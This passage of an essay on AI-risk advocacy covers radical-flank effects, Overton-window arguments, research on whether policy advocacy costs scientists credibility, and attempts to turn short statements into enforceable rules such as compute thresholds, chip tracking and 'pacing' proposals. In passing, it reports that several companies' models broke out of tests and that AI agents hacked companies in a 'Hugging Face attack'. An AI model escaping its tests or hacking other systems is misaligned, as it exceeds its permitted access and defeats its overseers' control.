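The United Nations held a climate conference in the same fortnight, so the news was full of climate change anyway. Social Change Lab replies that if the conference explained the result, people who had heard more about Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies. Instead, they had become slightly less supportive, though that could be chance. The reply is reasonable, but people who follow the news closely will hear more about both organisations, whatever the organisations do.

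Even if the effect is real, it is small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. The rise in awareness would therefore explain about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people fake newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but in an American one with 455 it only lowered support for the radicals. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, did not replicate the effect that Simpson and colleagues had found. In its experiment, extreme protests reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the protest,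 the more support fell. Extreme protests also reduced support for the protesters' cause in the three experiments in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics alienated people from the activists with no sign of harm to the wider movement.

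Radicals therefore sometimes help moderate groups, but none of this research shows that they increase overall support for a policy, which a campaigner for compulsory AI audits would need. There is better evidence that they attract attention. According to Waging Nonviolence, the share of British people who called the environment the country's most important issue rose from about 18 to 28 per cent while the group Extinction Rebellion was blocking central London.

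### Should campaigners say what they really want?

Nate Soares doesn't need any of these mechanisms to justify a large demand, because he thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless governments stop the race to superintelligence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that other worried people should be as open about their views as he is, because listeners notice embarrassment. In his view, a politician will treat belief in extinction risk as shameful if a campaigner does, but is more likely to take it seriously if she states it plainly and adds that Nobel laureates agree with her. As evidence, Soares pointed to the former national security officials who had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky.

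Self-censorship can also keep the window narrow. Suppose ten advisers each believe a minister should consider an international ban, but each thinks the idea is outside the window and talks about audits instead. The minister hears ten advisers recommend audits and concludes that no serious person wants a ban. This is another example of Kuran's preference falsification, except that the advisers are hiding their support for a policy rather than a worry.

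Soares's argument doesn't support demanding a ban in order to get audits. Someone who does that also isn't saying what she believes. Tegmark said his aim for the pause letter was to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown, which is closer to what Soares recommends.

Critics of bold demands worry that they hurt other advocates. Reid Hoffman raised this concern about the pause letter, as did some readers of Yudkowsky's essay on airstrikes. Opponents of regulation sometimes treat moderates as extremists. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, although the company had asked for far milder rules than a ban. He might have made the same accusation even if nobody had ever proposed a ban.

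Making large demands may also reduce an advocate's access to legislators. A legislator's assistant who decides that she is a crank won't invite her back, even if she later wants to propose a modest amendment on whistleblowers.

Much of this dispute is about tone, and people can be candid without making the largest demand. A campaigner can tell a minister that she thinks only a ban would be enough, but that she doesn't expect one this year and has come to talk about audits. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2 per cent and wants audits is also candid in asking for them. Soares has a strong case against hiding one's opinion, but that doesn't mean a group statement should contain the boldest opinion in the group.

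### What happened when ControlAI briefed politicians?

Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, and her colleagues met more than 70 British politicians from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. Slightly more than a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most knew little about AI. The advisers told them directly that it might cause human extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), García Martínez reports that the politicians were much more willing to listen than people in the field tend to assume.

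ControlAI also asked politicians to support a public statement. By December 2025 more than 100 had done so, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. This is good evidence that British politicians can talk about superintelligence without embarrassment.

ControlAI's campaign is weaker evidence that large demands succeed. *A Narrow Path* (2024), written by ControlAI's staff, proposed that nobody develop superintelligence for 20 years. The politicians endorsed a much milder statement, in which they describe superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security but ask the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The governing Labour Party had made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so the policy was already politically acceptable before ControlAI's campaign.

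The Overton window also hardly applies to the House of Lords, whose members never face an election. The account comes from the campaigners themselves, who could brief only politicians willing to meet them. Nobody knows how many of these politicians would have supported the statement after a more cautious briefing. ControlAI could find out by randomly choosing which politicians hear about the 20-year prohibition before being asked to support regulation.

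### From "pause" to "prohibition" to "pace"

FLI asked for a pause in 2023 and a prohibition in 2025. In 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from employees, asked for less than either: tools to pace development. If the Overton window had been moving steadily towards stricter measures, we would expect the employees to have asked for more than FLI had.

A supporter of bold demands could answer that this is how it should work, because "pace" sounds moderate to anyone who has recently heard "prohibition". That may be right, but FLI and the employees also had different needs. FLI's statement could succeed without the signatures of AI company heads, while the employees wanted as many of their colleagues as possible to sign. Soares thought the employees had softened their wording too much.

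The Overton window is about what politicians can support, and that seems to have changed between the White House press secretary's laughter in 2023 and the call by 22 politicians for compulsory tests in 2026.

The most obvious rival explanation is that AI became more capable and so more frightening. GPT-4 alarmed people in 2023 mainly because of what later models might do. By the summer of 2026, the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and several companies' models had broken out of tests. The 22 politicians issued their statement after the companies disclosed the break-outs. *Pacing the Frontier* was already circulating when OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, but the attack may have persuaded some people to sign.

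OpenAI's behaviour suggests the same. It didn't pause when FLI asked it to in 2023, but by Altman's account it did pause after the Hugging Face attack.

Polls give little sign that the letters changed many minds. About two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of delay both in the polls Tegmark cited in 2023 and in FLI's 2025 poll. The questions were different, so small changes wouldn't show, but most people seem to have favoured caution all along. If the letters influenced politicians, it may have been by showing them what voters already thought.

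The letters and the incidents may also have worked together. The economist Milton Friedman argued that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends "on the ideas that are lying around". By the summer of 2026, any politician who wanted to respond to the break-ins had been hearing about pauses, red lines and licences for years. But that would be a reason for campaigners to have proposals ready, and those proposals could be for audits as easily as for a ban.

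## Does signing a policy demand cost scientists their credibility?

A scientist who has a policy proposal may hesitate to sign it. If people see her as a campaigner, they may stop believing what she says about the danger. A minimal statement seems to avoid this problem, because she can warn people and leave the remedy to others.

The political scientist Roger Pielke's *SERIES: Making sense of science in policy and politics* describes four roles that experts can take in public life, drawn from his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. A critical review in American Scientist (2008) retells his example of a visitor who asks a local expert where to eat. The last column of the table applies these roles to AI.

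| Role | What the expert tells the visitor | What an expert might do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | What a healthy diet contains | Publish a method for detecting deception in AI models and leave it there |
| Science arbiter | The answers to whatever the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge | Tell a minister whether current models could help a novice make a virus |
| Issue advocate | To try one particular restaurant | Urge the minister to require licences |
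| Honest broker | What all the restaurants offer | Set out licences, audits, a pause and doing nothing, with the likely results of each |

Pielke accepts all four roles, and in the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he calls open advocacy a "noble role in any democracy". He objects to stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert presents a policy preference as if it followed from the science. In the restaurant example, she might tell the visitor that nutrition research points to her brother's pizzeria. An AI researcher does something similar if she says the science shows we need licences. Research can show what a model can do, but whether licensing is worthwhile also depends on what people value.

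Stealth advocacy can damage the science as well as the debate. People who dislike licences can't argue with a preference nobody has admitted to, so they attack the research instead.

### Tornadoes and abortion

The right role for a scientist depends on how much people's values agree and how certain the facts are. Pielke (2007) illustrates this in *Values* with two imaginary meetings. In the first, about 50 people are in an auditorium when someone shouts that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so they only need to know where the tornado is and how soon it will arrive. In the second, the same people must decide whether to allow abortion in their community, and no new measurement will make them agree.

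In Pielke's tornado example, a pure scientist or a science arbiter is enough. Dotson (2022) explains in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans* that when people disagree about values and the facts are uncertain, Pielke leaves scientists a choice between advocacy and honest brokering.

AI risk resembles a tornado in that hardly anyone wants the disaster, which here is human extinction. But experts' estimates of the danger run from almost nothing to near certainty, and people disagree about how much medical progress or income they would give up to reduce it. By Pielke's test, a scientist who wants to influence AI policy should therefore either argue openly for a measure or help set out the options.

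### Where the AI texts belong

The *International AI Safety Report* is mostly the work of science arbiters. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international bodies oversees it. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations. It also does some honest brokering. The first full edition, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" without recommending a choice: governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be unnecessary, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

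Pielke thinks committees with good connections to policymakers should do this kind of work, because one person can rarely set aside her own biases or know everything relevant.

The signers of the 2023 extinction statement were advocates, though very mild ones. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice of policies, and they excluded little more than doing nothing. The statement is harder to classify because it looks like a finding, since scientists signed it and newspapers reported it as a warning about a danger. But no experiment can establish what "should be a global priority", and knowing how neural networks learn doesn't qualify anyone to rank AI against climate change or poverty.

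A careful reader can see from the word "should" that the demand is a judgement, so the signatories weren't stealth advocates. Someone who later cited their signatures as scientific proof that governments must adopt licences would be.

The pause letter, which called for a six-month halt, is open advocacy. So are the red lines from Beijing and the policy paper that Bengio, Hinton and others published in *Science*. The paper is the least clear case because it appeared in a scientific journal, where a hurried reader could mistake its demands for research findings. But Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wrote plainly what they wanted governments and companies to do, and readers can accept their account of the risks while rejecting the remedies.

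Bengio has taken part in all of these, and he separates the roles mainly by using different documents. For example, the *Singapore Consensus* is about research priorities, and when he signed the economists' statement, he gave his own political views in a separate text.

This works only if readers notice which document they are reading. A journalist who quotes Bengio in favour of a prohibition may well introduce him as the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, and readers who dislike the prohibition may then distrust the report. Pielke worries similarly about scientific advisory bodies, and thinks some of them lost legitimacy by drifting into advocacy over COVID-19.

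### Six Facebook posts about the climate

Researchers have tested how advocacy affects credibility mostly with climate scientists. In 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented expert, Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts attributed to him. The team published the results in 2017, and Jacobs describes them and the posts in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

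| What Wilson posted | Nearest role | Effect on his credibility |
|---|---|---|
| A recent finding about carbon dioxide in the atmosphere | Science arbiter | The baseline |
| The finding, with the risks and effects of climate change | Science arbiter | No clear change |
| The pros and cons of two policies | Honest broker | No clear change |
| A call for action, without naming any | Issue advocate | No clear change |
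| A call to limit emissions from coal-fired power stations | Issue advocate | No clear change |
| A call to build more nuclear power stations | Issue advocate | A loss |

The fourth post most resembles the extinction statement, and the fifth is closer to the pause letter. If Wilson's readers were typical, a scientist who moves from a vague appeal to a specific demand risks little unless many people dislike the demand. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear power stations in a 2014 poll. Kotcher's team suspected that readers thought Wilson was using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear power. Pielke's stealth advocates deserve much the same suspicion.

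Only about 200 people read each post, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of credibility. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* (2016) points out that the experiment didn't cover opinion articles, rallies or statements by institutions. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, one of Kotcher's co-authors says it didn't cover party politics either. The co-author adds that Wilson looked like an older white man, the public's usual picture of a scientist, and that a woman might have had less freedom to advocate.

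The same research group then compared four subjects in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), which asked 2,453 Americans about a scientist who either gave only information or also supported a solution. The effect of supporting a controversial solution depended on the subject. It reduced the scientist's credibility when the subject was flu but increased it when the subject was severe weather. For climate change the difference was almost exactly zero, according to the corrected figures in *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019).

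*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch experiment that used Pielke's roles. In it, 996 people read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version. In the other version, he also told everyone to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Average credibility was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every group, and slightly higher for the advocate. Readers also found the advocate more caring, perhaps as much because of the story about his garden as because of the advice. But the people who cared least about climate change tended to find him less credible when he advocated, and the advice didn't make readers in general feel more called to act.

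Scientists who engage in activism seem to lose some credibility. *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism* reports two experiments, with 491 and 636 participants, in which people thought activist scientists were less competent and more hypocritical. Conventional activism reduced perceived competence only slightly and didn't make the scientist less persuasive. Signing a letter is milder than civil disobedience, so the findings on conventional activism are probably the better guide.

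### What people want from scientists, and what *Nature* did

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most countries, most people agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking. The survey covered 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. But people who support scientists' involvement in general can still be annoyed by a scientist who asks for a policy they oppose. That reaction would be consistent with the survey, in which only 42 per cent thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views.

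Learning that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020 made Trump supporters trust the journal much less, according to a preregistered experiment by Floyd Jiuyun Zhang that collected 4,260 responses. Zhang told randomly chosen participants about the endorsement. The Trump supporters among them also became less interested in the journal's information about COVID-19. The endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

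*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, by Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, reports that the original study found a large fall in Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and a considerably smaller one in their trust in American scientists. If AI letters work the same way, the people and organisations that sign a divisive demand risk losing more trust than colleagues who don't sign.

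Signing an AI letter probably doesn't affect scientists' credibility in quite the same way as *Nature*'s endorsement of a candidate, because the signers backed policy measures. A Trump voter could sign FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence, as Steve Bannon did.

### Are AI scientists different?

None of these experiments was about AI. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* warns against assuming that the public sees all scientific occupations the same way. There is evidence that AI scientists are unusual in two ways.

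In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), a panel of American adults rated the trustworthiness of AI scientists at 2.97 out of 5 in February 2025, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. People were especially worried that AI scientists' work would have unintended consequences. A climate scientist who loses some credibility through advocacy has more left than an AI scientist would.

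On the other hand, liberals and conservatives disagreed much less about AI scientists than about other scientists. The gap in their overall ratings was 0.28 points for AI, 0.85 for science in general and 1.32 for climate science in an earlier round. An AI researcher who supported a regulation in early 2025 was therefore less likely to lose the trust of one political side. That may have changed since, because Anthropic's disputes with the White House and the Pentagon could have led Americans to associate AI safety with one party.

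The distrust might help a scientist who asks to slow her own field down, because people who worry that AI scientists are careless may find her more responsible than they expected. But they may also suspect her of advertising. An experiment could test this by telling different groups that the same researcher had signed the extinction statement, the pause letter or neither.

Ministers and AI developers are also an audience, but the experiments didn't survey them. Reid Hoffman's complaint about the pause letter suggests that developers may be less forgiving than the general public.

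### Can anyone describe a risk without values?

The reviewer in American Scientist thought Pielke's scheme was too simple, because scientists already make value judgements when they collect and organise information. If so, the *International AI Safety Report* involves value judgements even though it contains no recommendations.

Suppose a small trial finds that novices with an AI model complete five of ten laboratory steps, and novices without one complete four. The report's writers have to decide whether to call this evidence of danger. If they do and the difference was chance, companies may restrict a harmless product, but if they don't and the difference was real, people may die. The data don't determine how to weigh these mistakes against each other. The writers also have to choose which dangers get a chapter.

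Bodies that avoid recommendations can still be accused of stealth advocacy. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke made this accusation against the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, because of assumptions in its analysis. Merely discussing a danger may make a scientist look political. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* predicted that people would think a scientist more left-wing if she talked about climate change's risks, and more right-wing if she talked about marijuana's.

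The reviewer also doubted that experts should always widen the range of policy options. In 1984 a British committee proposed allowing researchers to experiment on human embryos only up to 14 days old. The committee narrowed the options and so gave people with opposed values a limit they could accept. The scientists in Beijing could defend their red lines in the same way.

The line between describing and advocating is blurry, but open advocacy is still better than hidden advocacy. A reader of the pause letter knows that the signers want six months without larger models. She can ask who would benefit, look for a better remedy, and still believe them about the danger. If scientists express a preference only through the evidence they choose, she has to notice it before she can question it. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research that found a persuasive tone reduced trust in scientists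 when people had expected information, but not when the scientists were open about their motives.

A minimal text therefore protects a scientist's credibility with the general public less than she might think. It mainly spares her from backing an unpopular remedy, and backing a popular one would probably do her little harm. Polls suggest that a pause is fairly popular in the United States. Advocating the bombing of data centres is more likely to damage her credibility, as advocating nuclear power damaged Wilson's.

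The extinction statement is open about its value judgement, but it leaves out how much the signers would give up to reduce the risk. Someone else can therefore attach a policy to the statement and claim that hundreds of scientists support it. A signer can guard against this by publishing which policies she would and wouldn't support, and separating her scientific claims from her opinions.

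## How does a short statement become a policy someone can carry out?

Few signers of short statements publish a list of specific policies, so a minister who believes their warning still has nothing to put before parliament. Organisers usually leave the details to a longer paper, which someone writes after the short statement has attracted attention and signatures. The signers don't have to endorse that paper.

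A rule that officials can enforce needs at least six things that short texts mostly lack. Suppose a government wants to stop cod fishing until stocks recover. It needs a definition of cod fishing, a threshold for accidental catch, a body in charge, a way to check what is in the hold, a penalty for skippers who cheat, and an end date, or at least a test for when fishing may resume. The extinction statement contains none of these for AI. The pause letter included a minimum length for the pause and a rough threshold.

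### FLI's policy paper

FLI followed up the letter in April 2023 with *Policymaking in the Pause*, which makes seven recommendations to governments. They expand on measures from the letter, including outside audits, national AI agencies, control over access to large amounts of computing power, and ways to track leaks of AI models. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked online the month before.

A legislator could learn from the paper what FLI generally wanted from governments, but little about the pause. FLI's staff still hadn't settled how much computation would make a system "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI published the paper in its name alone, so the letter's signers didn't have to accept or reject it, and nobody knows how many agreed with it.

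Governments later set their own thresholds. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It's unclear whether FLI influenced the order, because the White House had already been discussing AI safety with the companies for months.

### Turning "superintelligence" into something an inspector can count

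*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out in much more detail how a prohibition like the one in FLI's 2025 sentence could work in practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, published the report in November 2025, less than four weeks after FLI's statement. They had probably written most of it beforehand.

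They define superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An inspector couldn't enforce a ban based on this definition, because the only sure way to find out whether a system meets it is to build the system. So they replace the word in several steps with things people can count.

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and using more of them generally produces a more capable model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone could carry out smaller runs.

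Inspectors can see computer chips, unlike the calculations that run on them. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so the rule wouldn't affect people with gaming computers.

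A rough calculation shows how the limit on chips supports the limit on training. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half of what an H100 can do at low precision, 16 of them would reach the prohibited level after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about two years. Someone with 16 chips in a basement would therefore need a lot of patience to break the ban. But the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so they could secretly carry out some of the runs that are supposed to need approval.

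Inspectors inside the monitored buildings would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They would need constant physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the checking.

The threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. If the computation needed for a given result fell to a third of the previous year's amount each year, after four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 81 times as much today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods.

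| What a policy needs | FLI's statement | The proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Threshold | None | 10^24 FLOP for prohibition, 10^22 for monitoring |
| Responsible body | None | An executive council, at first of the United States and China |
| Verification | None | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |
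| Sanction | None | Legal prohibitions, and economic sanctions against countries that resist joining |
| End | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | When developers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps after decades |

Each step makes the prohibition easier to enforce but moves it further from the statement people signed. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nobody considers it superintelligent, yet this agreement would ban training another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they think a limit set too high would do far more harm than one set too low.

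The report also acknowledges the plan's drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might expose secrets, and investors would lose money. It argues that both superpowers have to take part, because an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Nobody has asked the signers of FLI's sentence about this plan, but some would surely object. Steve Bannon has campaigned against the Chinese government for years and would be unlikely to welcome a council that gives it an equal say. The report has no list of supporters, and it admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

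### Turning "pace" into rules

After *Pacing the Frontier*, several people tried to supply the missing details within a few months, and they disagreed about who should act.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, objected that the employees hadn't specified what form any intervention should take or offered evidence strong enough to convince lawmakers. thezvi agreed that both were missing, but thought putting them in the letter would have been a serious mistake.

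In August, Fist and his colleague Saif Khan published their own plan on the blog noahpinion. They called pacing "vague" and asked, among other things, which kinds of automated AI research it should cover. Under their plan, the government would set thresholds for the kinds likely to pose severe risks. It would then encourage companies to move staff and chips from that research to safety work and practical uses of AI. They thought innovation as a whole might not slow at all.

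The evidence Fist and Khan collected is mixed. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar time. But an independent index of AI capabilities showed no recent acceleration. Fist and Khan therefore looked for measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, such as requiring more openness about automated research and developing ways to verify what companies do. They had seven such goals and promised 23 specific recommendations.

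One goal was to extend the American lead in AI. A reader pointed out that this seemed to require speeding up the same model development that they might want to slow.

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California appealed to the companies instead. They had led the work on what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier AI companies to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the companies would negotiate together and outsiders could verify.

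This was more specific about who should act and how soon than the employees' request was. But the legislators didn't propose a speed, a threshold or a penalty. They also asked competitors to agree on limits, which could conflict with federal competition law, and state legislators can't exempt companies from that law. They presented the framework as an addition to government action, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

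Dario Amodei had signed the employees' letter, and later in September he published a plan with three steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that:

1. each frontier AI company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it;
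3. democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step has a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The other two steps had no numbers or dates.

Amodei didn't think his proposal vindicated the 2023 pause letter. He argued that slowing down made little sense then because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of later models by studying such weak ones, which he compared to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Someone who had wanted the pause to allow time for setting up regulators and audits could answer that this work doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

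Altman promised that OpenAI would take the first step too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold off on releasing new capabilities instead. That would leave out most of what Amodei wanted, because he worried about companies using unreleased models to build the next ones.

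Governments were less supportive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The newspaper had some basis for this, since Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips away from China and insisted that a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Scher and colleagues' plan would probably lose the support of American nationalists because it would share control with China, and Amodei's would lose China's support because it would protect the American lead.

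### What the White House accepted

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- The company monitors what its models can do, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
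- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the results and has problems fixed.

The accord is more specific than the employees' letter about what each company should set up, and it has a president's backing. But it doesn't limit the pace of anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies can choose their own auditors and have no common testing method, and the accord creates no new law.

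The accord kept something close to Amodei's first step. Dropping his second probably helped to bring in other signers, including Meta, although Zuckerberg had complained in July about talk of doom, and a president who had just refused to slow down. This wasn't a complete loss for the employees, who had asked for the tools needed to pace AI development. Outside evaluators could become one of those tools, since a company can't prove that it has slowed down if nobody is allowed to look inside.

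An executive order issued the same day shows another risk of leaving a term undefined. It told officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If that definition covers ordinary AI, a prohibition on "superintelligence" would mean something very different in American law from what FLI intended.

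### A first number, and a dispute about access

Amodei (2026) gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for a law. One of them, speed limits on AI that improves itself, includes the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to train the next. It took four months to get from the word "pace" to a number of days, and the number was still one company head's proposal.

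More detail also gave people more to dispute. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies that prefer a single national rule have reason to oppose that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supported Amodei on state laws but doubted that audits would be effective, because he thought a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed very little.

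The promise about evaluators also ran into difficulty. Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, but thezvi found that the AI companies weren't giving them everything an employee can see, in order to protect trade secrets. The phrase "employee-like access" had sounded fairly precise in September, but it left room for disagreement about which files an evaluator may open.

### Did the letter cause any of this?

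*Pacing the Frontier* preceded all of these documents but didn't necessarily prompt them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the letter appeared, and in early June Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a pause. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so the company's endorsement can't count as a concession that its employees won.

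The best evidence of influence comes from the Institute for Progress. One of its staff, oliviahelens, writes that the institute released its 23 recommendations in response to the letter.

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the letter and linked to it, but he attributed his change of mind to the recent acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face attack. He had already argued for government powers over dangerous models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The five legislators also wrote about pacing the frontier, and cited reports of AI agents hacking companies as the reason for their urgency. The companies' promise about hacking in the accord reads like a response to the attack, and the word "pace" doesn't appear in the accord's four layers.

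The letter may therefore have influenced the vocabulary more than the decision to act. Amodei might have written much the same essay without it, under another title. There might have been an institute's plan but no accord if the attack had not happened.

### The Red Lines deadline

The Red Lines call gave governments until 31 December 2026 to reach an international agreement on red lines. By late November there was no sign of one, and even the organisers' more modest plan, for states to start negotiations by the deadline, looked very unlikely to succeed.

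Autonomous weapons had been on the UN's agenda the longest of the organisers' examples. On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, states agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, but they still hadn't agreed to negotiate the ban that thousands of researchers had requested eleven years earlier. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Most countries favoured work towards a treaty. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

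Four days later, a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union. This was not the General Assembly resolution the organisers had hoped for. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), Russia proposed it, and North Korea was among the co-sponsors. It covers sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI, but not military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

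Some of the missing content already exists. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website points to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which began a list of ways to misuse AI for chemical weapons in March 2026. Experts can write such a list without waiting for a treaty. But a better list wouldn't have changed the American position, because the US representative rejected global governance of AI altogether at the Security Council in September. China's representative called for limits and close cooperation.

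### Names first or details first?

Starting with a short text lets organisers find out who supports them before anyone spends months on a draft. It can also prompt others to do the work, as the employees' letter did at the Institute for Progress. But nobody may follow up, or the follow-up may have no force. In 2018, for example, the California legislature endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles in a non-binding resolution.

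Even a serious effort to turn a short statement into policy can lose the statement's prominent signatories. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI opposed. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had signed the Center's one-sentence statement on AI risk a year earlier, but the statement gave him no reason to support the bill.

Writing the details first means they are ready when politicians suddenly want them. Fist and Khan worry that politicians under pressure will otherwise choose something crude, and cite a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow medical uses of AI along with dangerous research. Scher and colleagues likewise want measures ready for negotiation once world leaders decide to act. But no government has adopted their report, which sets out a threshold, a council and a plan for inspections, and they acknowledge that its numbers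 will be out of date if the political will takes years to develop.

Neither kind of work has to be finished before the other starts. The five legislators had already passed laws in their own states when they asked the companies for something new. Scher and colleagues' report came out so soon after FLI's statement that the details must have been largely ready before the names were public. Neither group had the agreement of the people who would have to comply.

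Fist and Khan suggest that details may sometimes produce that agreement. Some people oppose pacing because they don't believe AI can speed up its own development very much. They might accept a rule that applies only above a specified rate, much like the if-then commitments in the *Science* paper. Both sides would still have to agree on how to measure the rate and who gets to measure it.
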